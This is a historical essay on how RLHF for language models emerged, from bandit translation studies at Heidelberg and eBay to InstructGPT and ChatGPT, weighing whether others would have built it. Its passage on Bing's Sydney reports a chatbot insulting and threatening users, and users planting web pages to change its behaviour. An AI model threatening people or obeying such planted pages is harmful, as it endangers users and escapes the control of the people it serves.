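A group led by Stefan Riezler at Heidelberg University meanwhile studied how a translation system could learn from its users. A user may be able to rate a translation, but won't supply the correct one or rate a hundred alternatives. Websites face a similar problem, called a contextual bandit problem, when they choose which headlines to show, but the number of possible translations grows exponentially with the length of the sentence. The group called its approach bandit structured prediction. *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy, 2016) applied it with simulated feedback, using BLEU scores computed from reference translations that were hidden from the learner.

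In June 2016, a year before the paper by Christiano and colleagues, *Stochastic Structured Prediction under Bandit Feedback* (Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues) analyzed a version that learns from comparisons. For each source sentence, the system picks one translation that its current weights favor and one that they disfavor. If the feedback shows that the disfavored one is better, the system adjusts its weights to make that mistake less likely. Otherwise it does not change them.

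They tested this on a translation system trained on the proceedings of the European Parliament, which had to adapt to translating news. Learning from comparisons raised its BLEU score from 26.5 to 27.3, while a system trained on correct news translations reached 28.3. This took 115,000 rounds, compared with 370,000 for learning from scores. A program made all the comparisons, and even 115,000 is far more than any user would answer.

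Sokolov and colleagues cited Joachims's work on clicks, Li's news recommender, and Yue and Joachims's earlier work on dueling bandits in search. An Amazon development center in Germany helped fund their research. The idea of training a text generator on comparisons therefore had a source in web search and a commercial sponsor before the 2017 paper.

In July 2017, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber asked in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* how much the noise in real ratings would matter. They noted that Facebook was already inviting users to give translations one to five stars, and that rating a translation is much cheaper than writing one. Their simulated raters also started from BLEU, but the program rounded the scores to a few levels, added random variation, and made some raters harsh or generous. To make the variation realistic, they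 studied 7,200 translations that several people had scored. A translation with an average score of 50 out of 100 could easily get anything from 20 to 80 from one person.

With undistorted scores, training raised the average sentence score by 2.8 points for German to English and 1.1 for Chinese to English. Making the scores vary as much as those of real people reduced these gains by about 30 percent. Rounding the scores to six or more levels made little difference, and even rounding them to 0 or 1 still produced a gain of at least a point. These results suggested that a network could learn from careless raters, provided their mistakes were random.

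In their abstract, Nguyen and colleagues called translation a natural problem for "reinforcement learning from human feedback", four years before the papers that Kaufmann and colleagues identify as the source of the term RLHF. They cited Cobot and the experiments with Sophie, but not the paper that Christiano and colleagues had published the month before, which is good evidence that the two groups arrived at the problem separately. However, Nguyen's group did not train a reward model of human ratings or ask people to judge its translations.

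### Star ratings at eBay

The first test with real customers went badly. It took place at eBay, where Julia Kreutzer of the Heidelberg group was an intern. eBay translated product titles from English to Spanish and let shoppers rate the translations. For *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (2018), Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues had 148,000 ratings of about 69,000 titles.

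Half of the titles averaged five stars. When three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the titles again, their average scores did not correlate with the shoppers' (−0.05). For example, shoppers gave the title of a packet of bean seeds one star, while the experts gave it 4.66. Shoppers might have given low ratings because they were annoyed with the product, its picture or the purchase, and eBay did not tell them what the stars meant. The experts agreed only slightly with one another, so titles made of strings of keywords may be hard to rate.

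The team tried several ways of learning from the log:

| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Original system | 28.38 |
| Star ratings as rewards | 28.19 |
| Randomly shuffled ratings as rewards | 28.19 |
| All logged translations treated as correct | 34.47 |
| Only five-star translations treated as correct | 34.35 |

Real ratings worked no better than shuffled ones. The large gains in the last two rows came from showing the system examples of product titles, which it had never seen. Choosing the five-star examples didn't help.

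A learned reward did not solve the problem either. The team trained a network to predict the star ratings and used its predictions as the reward in training. The predicted reward rose, but BLEU hardly changed and the output needed more edits to match the reference, because the reward model greatly overrated translations with major faults. Christiano and colleagues saw the same kind of failure in their Pong experiment.

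Shoppers' searches were more useful. If someone searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock) and clicked on a product, "candado" probably belonged in its translated title, even though the system had written "cerradura", another word for a lock. The team used 164,000 such searches to reward the system for words that matched the query. The share of query words that appeared in the titles rose to 68 percent, from 63 percent when the system only imitated the logged titles, and BLEU rose slightly to 34.52. The team had to combine this reward with ordinary training because the system would otherwise have learned to write only the query.

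Kreutzer's group evaluated these systems with automatic measures, and the paper doesn't cite Christiano and colleagues. It shows that a company was trying, for its own reasons, to train its translation product on human feedback. It also shows why such a company might have given up, because the feedback that was easiest to collect was useless as a reward.

### Eight hundred translations

The Heidelberg group suspected that the ratings, not the method, were at fault. A month later, in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) replaced the shoppers with university students who knew German and English. Sixteen students rated 800 English translations of German talks from 1 to 5, and 14 others compared the same translations in 400 pairs. The researchers repeated some items to check whether each rater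 was consistent.

The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement by chance. Agreement was low for both ratings (0.23) and comparisons (0.24). The researchers corrected the ratings for each person's habits by subtracting that person's average and dividing by how widely their scores varied, which raised agreement to 0.28, but comparisons can't be corrected this way. Students were somewhat more consistent with their own earlier answers when comparing (0.51) than when rating (0.40), though with so few people this difference could have been chance. Students found it hard to compare two translations that were similar or similarly bad.

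The group next trained two reward models, one to predict the corrected ratings and one to fit the comparisons using the Bradley-Terry formula. The ratings model agreed better with a measure based on human reference translations. The group then used the ratings model as the reward for training the translation network, which improved by over 1 BLEU point.

This was a small version of RLHF for text, with real human judgments, a reward model and a network that generated its own sentences. It used 800 translations, fewer than a tenth of the number Google's raters had scored in 2016. However, the gain was in BLEU, and the Google ratings had already shown that BLEU doesn't reliably reflect what people notice.

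Kreutzer and colleagues cited the 2017 paper, along with TAMER, as work that learns a reward function from people. They said their own approach differed because they collected all the ratings before training, and they criticized the earlier studies for not systematically testing how reliable the feedback was. The citation shows that they knew of OpenAI's work, but not that they got the idea from it. The group had worked on the same problem since before 2017 and gave the failure at eBay as a main motivation.

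The Heidelberg researchers repeated their criticism in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020), objecting that OpenAI's work on language and summaries had not evaluated the reliability of comparisons. That was not quite fair to Ziegler and colleagues, who reported that even they agreed with one another only about 60 percent of the time when choosing the best of four texts. But unlike the Heidelberg researchers, they did not compare ratings with preferences.

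### Summaries and conversations

Gao, Meyer and Gurevych (2018) applied preference learning to summarization at Darmstadt. They called their method APRIL, the name Akrour's group had given its method for robots. A user compares pairs of summaries, the program learns a ranking function, and reinforcement learning searches for the summary with the highest rank.

Simulated users supplied the preferences in this first study, but real people judged the results and preferred them to those of an earlier interactive method. *Preference-based Interactive Multi-Document Summarisation* (Gao, Meyer and Gurevych, 2019) then tested the approach with real users, who found it easy to give reliable preferences. The approach again outperformed the earlier method, which had needed several thousand rounds of feedback even from a perfect simulated user. The 2018 system built summaries from sentences selected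 from the source documents, so it didn't have to learn to generate sentences.

*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, July 2019) applied the KL approach to conversation. People talked to chatbots, and the researchers later derived several rewards from signals in the recorded conversations. They trained new bots on the recordings alone, so that no user had to talk to a bot that was experimenting. They then tested the new bots in conversations with people and found significant improvements over earlier methods of learning from recorded data. The bot chose among 20,000 words at each step, compared with 20 actions for the Cambridge restaurant guide.

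Böhm and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, came closest to OpenAI's method. They learned a reward for summaries from human evaluations and trained a summarizer on it with reinforcement learning, without needing a reference summary for each document. The work had German public research funding and cites both the Darmstadt method and Heidelberg's study of reliability.

Böhm's paper appeared in September 2019, the same month as OpenAI's first RLHF paper on language models, in which Ziegler and colleagues described it as concurrent work. So an academic group reached the combination without waiting for OpenAI to demonstrate it on text. Böhm's paper is weaker evidence that the group would have done so without the 2017 paper, which had been public for more than two years and which the Heidelberg study had discussed.

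Heidelberg's experiment preceded OpenAI's by 16 months. The main technical difference was the starting point. Kreutzer's group trained a translation system and a small separate network to predict ratings, whereas Ziegler's group started from GPT-2, a general language model with 774 million parameters, for both the policy and the reward model. With 5,000 human comparisons, the tuned model learned to continue stories in a requested style, and people preferred its text to the untuned model's 86 percent of the time. OpenAI's researchers discussed the work of Nguyen, Kreutzer, Gao and Jaques in their paper, so by 2019 ideas were also moving from text-generation researchers to OpenAI.

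## Would someone else have built it?

Böhm's group published a learned reward for summaries in the same month that OpenAI published its first RLHF paper on language models. Parallel work of this kind suggests that RLHF would have appeared even without safety-motivated researchers. Set out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The ingredients of RLHF already existed.
2. Several independent groups each had most of them.
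3. Companies had strong commercial reasons to want output that people liked.
4. So someone would probably have combined the ingredients.

The argument makes it very likely that someone would eventually have built RLHF for language models. Its weak points are that the pretrained language model came partly from OpenAI and that people could have had all the components without combining them.

### The ingredients

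| Ingredient | Who had it | Year | What they used it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise loss | Microsoft's search researchers, using a formula from 1952 | 2005 | Ranking web pages |
| Paid raters | Microsoft and Google | By 2005 | Grading search results |
| Learned reward | Dialogue researchers (PARADISE), then Knox and Stone (TAMER) | 1997, 2008 | Scoring phone calls, training game-playing agents |
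| RL on neural text | Facebook, then Google | 2015, 2016 | Raising automatic scores for headlines and translations |
| KL penalty | Jaques's group, which included researchers at Google | 2016 | Keeping melodies close to a trained network's style |
| Capable pretrained language model | OpenAI (GPT) and Google (BERT) | 2018 | Many language tasks |

Five of the six ingredients existed by the end of 2016, and none of them depended on worries about advanced AI. The exception is the sixth, the pretrained model. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in Transformer, argues that a university lab could in theory have produced GPT, because training a language model at the time took only a handful of graphics processors. But it was OpenAI that produced it, a year after Google introduced the transformer, the network design that GPT uses. Google released BERT the same year as GPT, but built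 it to interpret text rather than write it.

Ingredients can also exist for a long time before anyone combines them. The blog (Roughly) Daily quotes an essay by Brian Potter, which says that the scientific and technical predecessors of the maser, the forerunner of the laser, were in place for decades before the physicist Charles Townes saw how to combine them. There was no comparable wait for RLHF. When OpenAI combined the ingredients in 2019, researchers had been training neural text generators with RL for only four years, and GPT was a year old. So we can't tell from the dates whether the combination was hard to think of.

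### How close other groups came

| Group | What it had | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft search, 2005 | Paid raters, pairwise loss, a learned scorer | A policy to train |
| Wirth's group, 2016 | Comparisons, a learned reward, RL | Text |
| Cambridge dialogue group, 2016 | Callers' ratings, a learned reward, RL | A system that wrote its own sentences |
| Google's translation team, 2016 | Paid raters, RL on neural text | A reward learned from the ratings |
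| MILABOT, 2017 | Paid raters, a learned reward, RL | Feedback training for the programs that wrote the replies |
| Heidelberg group, 2018 | Ratings and comparisons, a learned reward, RL on neural text | A general language model |

Several of these groups drew on the same earlier work, so they were not independent of one another. For this question, however, they need only have been independent of safety-motivated researchers, because the earlier work would still have existed without those researchers.

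More importantly, several of these groups lacked a program that could write good text on any subject, and more work on rewards would not have made up for that. Once such a program existed, all of them could have used it, and the Heidelberg group would have needed to change little besides its starting model.

### What companies wanted

Google paid raters, Facebook surveyed its users and eBay collected star ratings, all for ordinary business reasons.

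But RLHF is only one way to use that information. A company could use predicted judgments only to choose among a model's replies, as Google did with LaMDA, or it could train the model only on demonstrations. So commercial demand would very likely have led companies to use human judgments to shape what language models write, but it is somewhat less likely to have led them to RLHF.

Companies would have had a financial reason to train the model with the scorer rather than only pick replies with it. A company that picks the best of 16 replies has to generate all 16 every time someone asks a question. If it trains the model to produce replies that the same scorer rates highly, it can generate just one. With millions of users the saving is large, and the engineers would already have the scorer.

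### How often inventions have several inventors

Sociologists have collected cases of simultaneous discovery, which they call multiples, for more than a century. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 in 1922, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and the telephone (Bell and Gray). Robert Merton had more than 260 by 1961. He concluded that all discoveries are "in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*) and that it is discoveries made only once that need explaining. One of his reasons was that Henry Cavendish left many discoveries unpublished and other people later made them again. Merton (1963) added that both Marxists and anti-Marxists had noticed how often multiples occur.

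Such lists are poor evidence of how common multiples are, because their compilers looked for multiples and did not count discoveries made by only one person. The entries are also often loose matches. INSEAD Knowledge reports that critics attacked the 1922 list for being imprecise about what counts. *Essays on the Production and Commercialization of New Scientific Knowledge* (Bikard, 2013) recounts the economist Jacob Schmookler's objection that the electric telegraphs of Henry, Morse and others "were not the same telegraphs". The same objection applies to calling PARADISE an early RLHF, because its learned reward was only loosely similar to RLHF's.

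Bikard also describes a model by Derek de Solla Price that helps separate the questions. A thousand blindfolded men each reach for one of a thousand apples at random. About 368 apples are left untouched. About 368 men get an apple to themselves, and the other 632 reach for the same apple as at least one other man. So if a man who picked an apple had stayed at home, the chance that someone else would have picked it is 63 percent. A list of multiples includes only discoveries that correspond to apples two or more men reached for. It leaves out those made by only one person, and nobody can list those that haven't been made.

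The 63 percent depends on how many people are looking. If an average of λ other people reach for an apple, the chance that none of them gets it is e^(−λ). With λ = 3 this is 5 percent, and with λ = 0.03 it is 97 percent. λ varies widely among real discoveries. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, looked for groups of highly cited papers that each displaced the same earlier work, and found that a few ideas attract far more discoverers than Price's model allows. They took this as support for Merton's view that breakthroughs are inevitable, but papers can displace the same work without making the same discovery. The index they used is also fragile. One missing citation can move it from one end of its scale to the other, according to *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025).

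Better estimates start from all discoveries in some field and count the multiples among them. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews several:

- In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists, 1.2 percent said someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If the average project was half finished, the risk for a whole project was about 2.5 percent.
- In structural biology, where researchers deposit protein models in a shared database before publication, 2.9 percent of proteins had more than one independent discoverer.
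- US patent officials ruled on 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first between 1998 and 2014, or about 0.02 percent of the patents granted from applications in a comparable period.

If the chance that someone else publishes an idea is 2 to 3 percent a year, there is a 54 to 67 percent chance that nobody will publish it in twenty years. RLHF could easily have gone undiscovered at those rates, but they are averages over mostly unimportant work, and important problems attract more people. For example, the most popular group of related proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. At 10 percent a year, the chance that nobody publishes the idea in twenty years falls to 12 percent.

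Potter tried the opposite approach in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* He took about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970 and looked for other attempts at each. He found other attempts for 105 of them, and successes or near-successes for 72. His starting list didn't favor multiples, which makes it better than the older lists. But his standard was generous, because he counted a 1926 patent for a transistor that its inventor almost certainly could not have built. By that standard, the Heidelberg experiment would easily make RLHF a multiple.

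Clancy thinks the most fragile ideas are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people work on them. RLHF only partly fits this description. Many researchers already knew that automatic metrics were a bad guide to what readers want, and several groups were working on that problem, but few of them could have known that the solution would help turn language models into a mass-market product. The chance of rediscovery was therefore probably far above the average for a scientific paper. The general statistics aren't enough to estimate it, and the work of particular groups is better evidence.

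### Does hindsight create the path?

Looking back from InstructGPT, we can find a precursor for each of its parts, which makes the earlier work seem to lead towards it. In 2015, people saw many possible directions. Explanatory debugging, in which users directly correct a program's reasons, had good experimental results that year and would have been an equally plausible precursor to some other method, but it never became the standard way to train anything. The table of ingredients has the same hindsight bias because it lists only what RLHF turned out to need.

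To correct for hindsight, we can look at what researchers said they were trying to do before they knew the outcome. In 2016 and 2017, the groups led by Sokolov, Su and Nguyen all described training language systems on users' judgments as their goal, and Sokolov's and Su's groups had already considered comparisons. So hindsight exaggerates how directly the early work on robots and search led to RLHF, but the link between the work on text and RLHF is not just a product of hindsight.

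### Why didn't Google do it?

Google is the hardest case for the argument that someone else would have built RLHF. By the end of 2016, its translation team had nearly everything it needed to do so, and some Google researchers had worked on the KL penalty. But when OpenAI published its first paper on RLHF for language models almost three years later, Google had not yet published one.

Part of the explanation is that translation had little to gain from human feedback, because human reference translations were plentiful and the network's translations were already good. eBay tried training on its shoppers' ratings and saw no improvement. Human feedback is more promising for an assistant that answers any question, because there is usually no reference answer and the raw model often fails to do what the user asked.

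This explains why a sensible company might have waited, but it also shows that having the parts and the money is not enough. Somebody has to think that combining the parts is worth several months of a team's time. Some people at OpenAI thought so before there was a product to improve, partly for safety reasons. Google in particular would not necessarily have filled the gap, but the argument requires only that at least one group somewhere would have.

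### Work that came after the 2017 paper

Much of the evidence from text generation dates from 2018 and 2019, after Christiano and colleagues had published their 2017 paper. The Heidelberg study of 800 translations cites that paper. If the paper prompted later experiments, they can't show what would have happened without it.

This objection doesn't apply to work that appeared before Christiano's paper or shows no sign of its influence. That work includes Wirth's learned reward, the Cambridge phone system, Sokolov's comparisons and Nguyen's simulated ratings. It also includes the eBay project, which grew out of the Heidelberg group's existing research and whose paper doesn't cite Christiano's. These examples are enough to show that other people were heading towards RLHF for text. But the full combination of human judgments, a reward model and a network that writes its own sentences appears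 only after Christiano's paper, so no example of that last step is entirely free of the objection.

Published work can also understate how many people would have developed RLHF independently. Clancy points out that researchers who might have rediscovered something usually hear about it first and turn to other problems. After 2019, a group with the same idea had little reason to present it as new. Periods when scientists could not read one another's work are more informative, and they don't suggest that everything is rediscovered quickly. When the First World War cut off the exchange of journals, the subjects of papers on the two sides drifted further apart each year. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis spent 20 years stuck on a problem of a kind that Soviet mathematicians had studied extensively. But those communities had lost access to a whole literature, while the Heidelberg group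 would have lacked only a few papers without the safety-motivated researchers.

### Could academics have done it without large models?

GPT-3 was far beyond a university's budget, so academics could not have built InstructGPT at full size, but they didn't need that scale to show that the method worked. Ziegler's group used the much smaller GPT-2, which OpenAI had released publicly, and the InstructGPT results later confirmed that the method can have a large effect on a small model.

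Turning a demonstration into a product is harder. Bikard examined 39 discoveries that university and company teams had made at about the same time. The company teams later produced more than three times as many inventions from them. If RLHF for language models had first appeared only in a university, it might have remained a paper until a company with a large model had a use for it. The objection is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that the method would have been adopted quickly than to doubt that it would have appeared at all.

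It is also unclear where academics would have got even a medium-sized model. Ziegler's group used one from OpenAI, whose founders started it partly out of concern for safety. Whether that model would have existed depends on which people we imagine removing from history.

### Who counts as safety-motivated?

Christiano is the clearest case of a researcher motivated by alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, his justification for working on RLHF from 2017 to 2020 starts from his views about alignment. But a researcher who cared only about the 2017 paper's other aim, making reinforcement learning more widely usable, could have done the same experiments.

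John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, is harder to classify. He helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and later the InstructGPT paper, but he was also the lead author of the 2017 PPO paper, which presented PPO as a simple and efficient algorithm for reinforcement learning in general. Sadigh's concern with safe cars is a safety motive in the ordinary sense, but not in the sense used here. Academics working on language probably had no unstated concern about advanced AI, since David Krueger of the University of Montreal told the publication *Transformer* that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe".

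A narrow definition includes only people who would not have worked on human feedback without the safety reason. Without Christiano and perhaps a few others, OpenAI would still have had GPT-2, PPO, Schulman and a need for products. It would be surprising if nobody there had then trained a language model on human preferences.

A broad definition covers everyone who gave safety as one of their reasons. Removing them would take away most of the team behind the 2017 paper, Schulman, and arguably OpenAI and DeepMind as organizations. The people left, at Google, Microsoft, Facebook and the universities, would still have had the transformer, the raters and the research on text, so RLHF for language models remains likely. But it would then depend on one of them deciding to build a large general-purpose text generator, which is a separate and less certain prediction.

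Supposing that the researchers had no concern about safety is also different from supposing that they were absent. Without that concern, Schulman would still have been an expert in policy gradients looking for problems to apply them to.

### A world without the safety founders

In October 2025 David Manheim, who works on AI risk, published a fictional history that uses something like the broad definition. In it, nobody makes AI risk famous, and neither DeepMind nor OpenAI exists. Google, Microsoft and some Chinese labs develop transformers for translation and other practical tasks. Cloud companies quietly introduce language models in 2021 as another service and regard them as clever parrots. Hardly anyone wants to train them on human preferences, because collecting the data is expensive and a list of banned words is easier to add. Customers learn to work around the models' faults.

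Cost is the least convincing part of this argument. For years, search companies had been paying far more raters than InstructGPT needed. It is more plausible that they would have neglected RLHF because they didn't see the point of it, as Google's record in translation suggests. A filter may be enough for business customers who use a model to process invoices, but when a public chatbot ignores half of what people ask, the problem is obvious and raters can help fix it.

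Some readers disagreed with Manheim about whether anyone would have built that chatbot. One thought that a world without the well-known writers on AI risk would look much like the real one, with different companies in the lead and less work on alignment. This reader argued that thinking machines were already familiar from science fiction and the Turing test, so people with better neural networks would have tried to make better chatbots. Another suggested that a maker of companion chatbots, such as Replika, would have moved to large language models as its users asked for more. Manheim answered that people wrongly treat technology as predetermined, and pointed to solar power, which he said the world had largely abandoned for a couple of decades. He also doubted that Microsoft and Facebook would have focused on language models if they had been leading the field.

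Manheim said that the story was not evidence, and the replies are not evidence either. Microsoft's XiaoIce is better evidence for the readers' side, because it shows that at least one large company wanted a popular chatbot before OpenAI existed. Preference training does eventually appear in Manheim's story, when academics in 2026 review studies of reinforcement learning from human preferences in business software and find that it reduces customers' complaints.

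## How much sooner did it arrive, and in what form?

In Manheim's story, preference training reaches language models about seven years later than it actually did. People arguing about the real history usually have much shorter delays in mind, but they don't all mean a delay to the same thing.

### The argument over ChatGPT

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, Christiano published a defense of his work on RLHF. Some people who worried about advanced AI thought the work had done harm, because it made language models more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. Christiano replied that somebody was bound to develop RLHF eventually. He also thought RLHF did not yet matter much to companies' profits, because imitating good examples worked nearly as well.

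Christiano's account of the early years gives some support to both sides. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments, which suggests that the idea needed a determined advocate. But his advocacy was not enough to get RLHF working on a language model by the first half of 2018, as he had hoped. In mid-2017 Alec Radford, who went on to develop GPT, helped him build a prototype with an older kind of network, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving started a larger team at OpenAI in 2018, which finished its first project in 2019 after building a good deal of infrastructure alongside the work on GPT-2. A group that began two years later would probably have finished much less than two years later, because it would have started with a better model.

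Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, objected that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that no other lab focused on AI capabilities had set up its own RLHF system by the time ChatGPT appeared. He did not count Anthropic, because many of its people had come from OpenAI. Habryka put the time between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, but it was nearly two and a half years, so the other labs had even longer to act. However, OpenAI announced the InstructGPT results only in January 2022, which left rivals ten months before ChatGPT's release to copy a method whose commercial value nobody had yet demonstrated.

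Christiano instead attributed ChatGPT's success to OpenAI training it to talk directly to users, making it easy for anyone to try, and releasing it when few people realized how much language models had improved. He thought a version trained only on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect. He also expected Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good without him. Habryka did not accept Schulman as an independent case, because Schulman had safety motives too.

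### Days, weeks and years

The two men also gave numerical estimates of the harm. These concern the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and are not estimates of how much sooner RLHF arrived.

| Who made the estimate | What they imagined removing | Resulting delay to AGI or powerful AI |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | A few days |
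| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks |
| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | 8 to 16 weeks |

Christiano called the first figure a wild guess. He thought he had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over the period, and 0.3 percent of four years is about four days.

The figures for ChatGPT came from a discussion of investment. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had increased investment in AI by $10 billion, out of $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano thought that an increase of 2 to 5 percent might bring AGI forward by a week or two, and that the release as a whole might bring it forward somewhat more. Habryka's estimate was larger because he expected the new money to go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment does, and because he thought ChatGPT might have set off a race between Google and Microsoft.

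Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, which would make RLHF's share four to eight weeks or more. But that share counts as an effect of safety-motivated research only if nobody else would have developed RLHF in time. The numbers also don't establish how much sooner RLHF arrived. It could have arrived three years later and delayed AGI by only a few weeks, if companies had managed nearly as well with a substitute.

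### Who had RLHF before ChatGPT

Richard Ngo, who had worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, reopened the argument in *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026). His essay traces how researchers who described their work as alignment helped build the first chatbots at three companies:

- At OpenAI, ChatGPT grew directly out of WebGPT, and took over much of its code. Schulman had presented WebGPT partly as an alignment project, on the grounds that a model that can look things up will be more honest. A researcher from the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".
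- At DeepMind, Irving, who had moved there from OpenAI, began the company's first large language model with Jack Rae in 2020. He then led the work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, recalled expecting the method to fail because it "seemed too easy".
- At Anthropic, former OpenAI staff trained an assistant with RLHF. They had the chatbot Claude before ChatGPT came out but held it back.

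If Habryka meant that no other large lab had RLHF, Sparrow is a counterexample. It hardly weakens his argument, though, because Irving had led RLHF work at OpenAI. The same small group of people was behind all three systems.

Ngo also concluded from this that although safety-motivated researchers often excused work that advanced AI by saying someone else would do it anyway, the most likely "someone else" was another safety-motivated researcher. This is a good reason to distrust the excuse when one member of the group uses it. It doesn't show what would have happened if the whole group had been absent, because outsiders had less reason to build RLHF while the group was already building it. In a later comment, Ngo said he was not confident about what would have happened without RLHF. His main complaint was that people had reasoned badly about it.

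Sam Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, replied that many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment problems, so progress on alignment will almost inevitably help sell those products. That gives even a company with no interest in AGI risk a reason to work on alignment. Another reader thought the safety community as a whole had brought AI capabilities forward by two to four years at most, since unrelated organizations were already scaling up neural networks in 2012.

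Google's LaMDA is the best example of what a large company did without this group's method. *LaMDA* (2022) appeared the same month OpenAI announced InstructGPT. Crowd workers labeled the chatbot's possible replies for quality and safety, and the model learned to predict their labels. When someone wrote to LaMDA, it generated several replies, discarded those with poor safety scores and sent the best of the rest. The labeled data was less than 0.001 percent of the size of the pretraining data, yet it improved both quality and safety. Google had a language model, paid raters and a learned scorer, but it did not use reinforcement learning to train the model on the scores.

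Meta took another approach with BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot it released in August 2022 to learn from its users' feedback, again without RLHF. Both companies changed course after ChatGPT, as did Chinese developers. Baidu listed RLHF among the techniques behind its chatbot ERNIE Bot in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, whose chat version it had trained with RLHF on more than a million human comparisons. Companies could evidently adopt the method within months once they had a reason to, but their speed is weaker evidence of when they would have found that reason on their own.

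### How much the reinforcement learning added

If supervised training alone would have produced much the same chatbot, it matters less when RLHF arrived. Ngo rejected Christiano's view that it would have, citing the finding that raters preferred the smallest InstructGPT model to the full-sized GPT-3. He added that this GPT-3 had been through supervised fine-tuning, and referred to a chart in the InstructGPT paper.

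The bracket is a mistake. The chart shows how often each model's answers beat those of the large supervised model, but the small InstructGPT model's reported win was over plain GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues write that these two models differ only in InstructGPT's training on human data. That would be untrue if the GPT-3 model had also learned from the contractors' demonstrations.

Another figure in the same paper suits Ngo's argument better. Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to the supervised model's 73 percent of the time, which is a score gap of 1.0 in the Bradley-Terry formula. Reinforcement learning therefore made a difference that raters could easily see when they compared answers. But a chatbot's users normally see only one answer, and might have been almost as impressed by the supervised model. The supervised model also depended partly on the raters' comparisons, because Ouyang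 and colleagues used the reward model's scores to choose which version of it to keep.

Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested that InstructGPT had probably overfitted to its raters. Ngo at first thought this made little difference, but later accepted that it could greatly reduce the measured effect. In the InstructGPT paper, new raters who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original raters did. Reward models trained on four groups of raters also predicted a fifth group's choices 69.6 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for the groups they were trained on. InstructGPT had therefore learned more than the habits of particular raters, though the new raters came from the same contracting firms and might have had similar tastes.

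OpenAI also offered developers two models that can be usefully compared. It trained text-davinci-002 to imitate human demonstrations and model outputs that raters had given the top score. It trained text-davinci-003 by reinforcement learning on a reward model. Christiano said he had seen comparisons that found a real but modest improvement. Another commenter agreed that the difference was small and attributed ChatGPT's popularity to its interface, since a similar model had been available to developers for months without causing a sensation. A third had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in a few informal Turing tests and thought ChatGPT was clearly better at conversation on the day it came out.

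These are impressions, and ChatGPT may have had other advantages, such as retaining more of the conversation. The comparison also can't show what models would have been like without human feedback, because both models were trained on ratings. Only text-davinci-003 was trained on them through reinforcement learning.

### What Sydney can show

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, insulted and threatened some users. Habryka thought it behaved this way because Microsoft had used the next best method after RLHF. He called Sydney "economically unviable" and predicted that Microsoft would need RLHF to fix it. In 2026, Ngo also cited Sydney as evidence that RLHF had made ChatGPT pleasant to use, and stated as fact that Microsoft had not used RLHF to train Sydney.

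That statement has a weak basis. Habryka relied on a guess by Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, who had inferred Sydney's training from its behavior. Using the same behavior as evidence of what happens without RLHF is close to circular. Another commenter accepted the guess but thought Microsoft had done the supervised training badly, because Sydney repeated itself far more than text-davinci-002 or LaMDA, neither of which was trained with RLHF.

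Sydney also searched the web, and some users put up pages designed to change its behavior. ChatGPT did not have that problem at its release. Microsoft's first remedy was to limit conversations to five turns, which required no training. The episode still shows that a chatbot's worst answers can matter more to a company than its average ones, and tests on ordinary questions may miss those worst answers. One commenter suspected that RLHF improved good answers only modestly and did more to prevent bad ones. If so, Christiano's comparisons would have understated RLHF's commercial value.

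### What companies could have used instead

Supervised training is the most likely substitute, and its quality depends on the examples. The cheapest way to get them is to reuse existing datasets. Researchers did this in 2021 when they rewrote standard language tasks as instructions to make two collections, FLAN and T0. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on each collection, and raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78 percent of the time and to the T0 model 79 percent of the time. The model trained on contractors' demonstrations also did better than both. Public datasets consist mostly of tasks that a program can grade, such as classification, whereas about 57 percent of the requests from OpenAI's customers were for brainstorming or open-ended writing.

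A company without RLHF would therefore have had to pay people to write many good answers. Habryka thought this would be laborious and give less control, for example over what a chatbot said about controversial subjects. Christiano thought these demonstrations gave more detailed control than comparisons, but produced a worse model.

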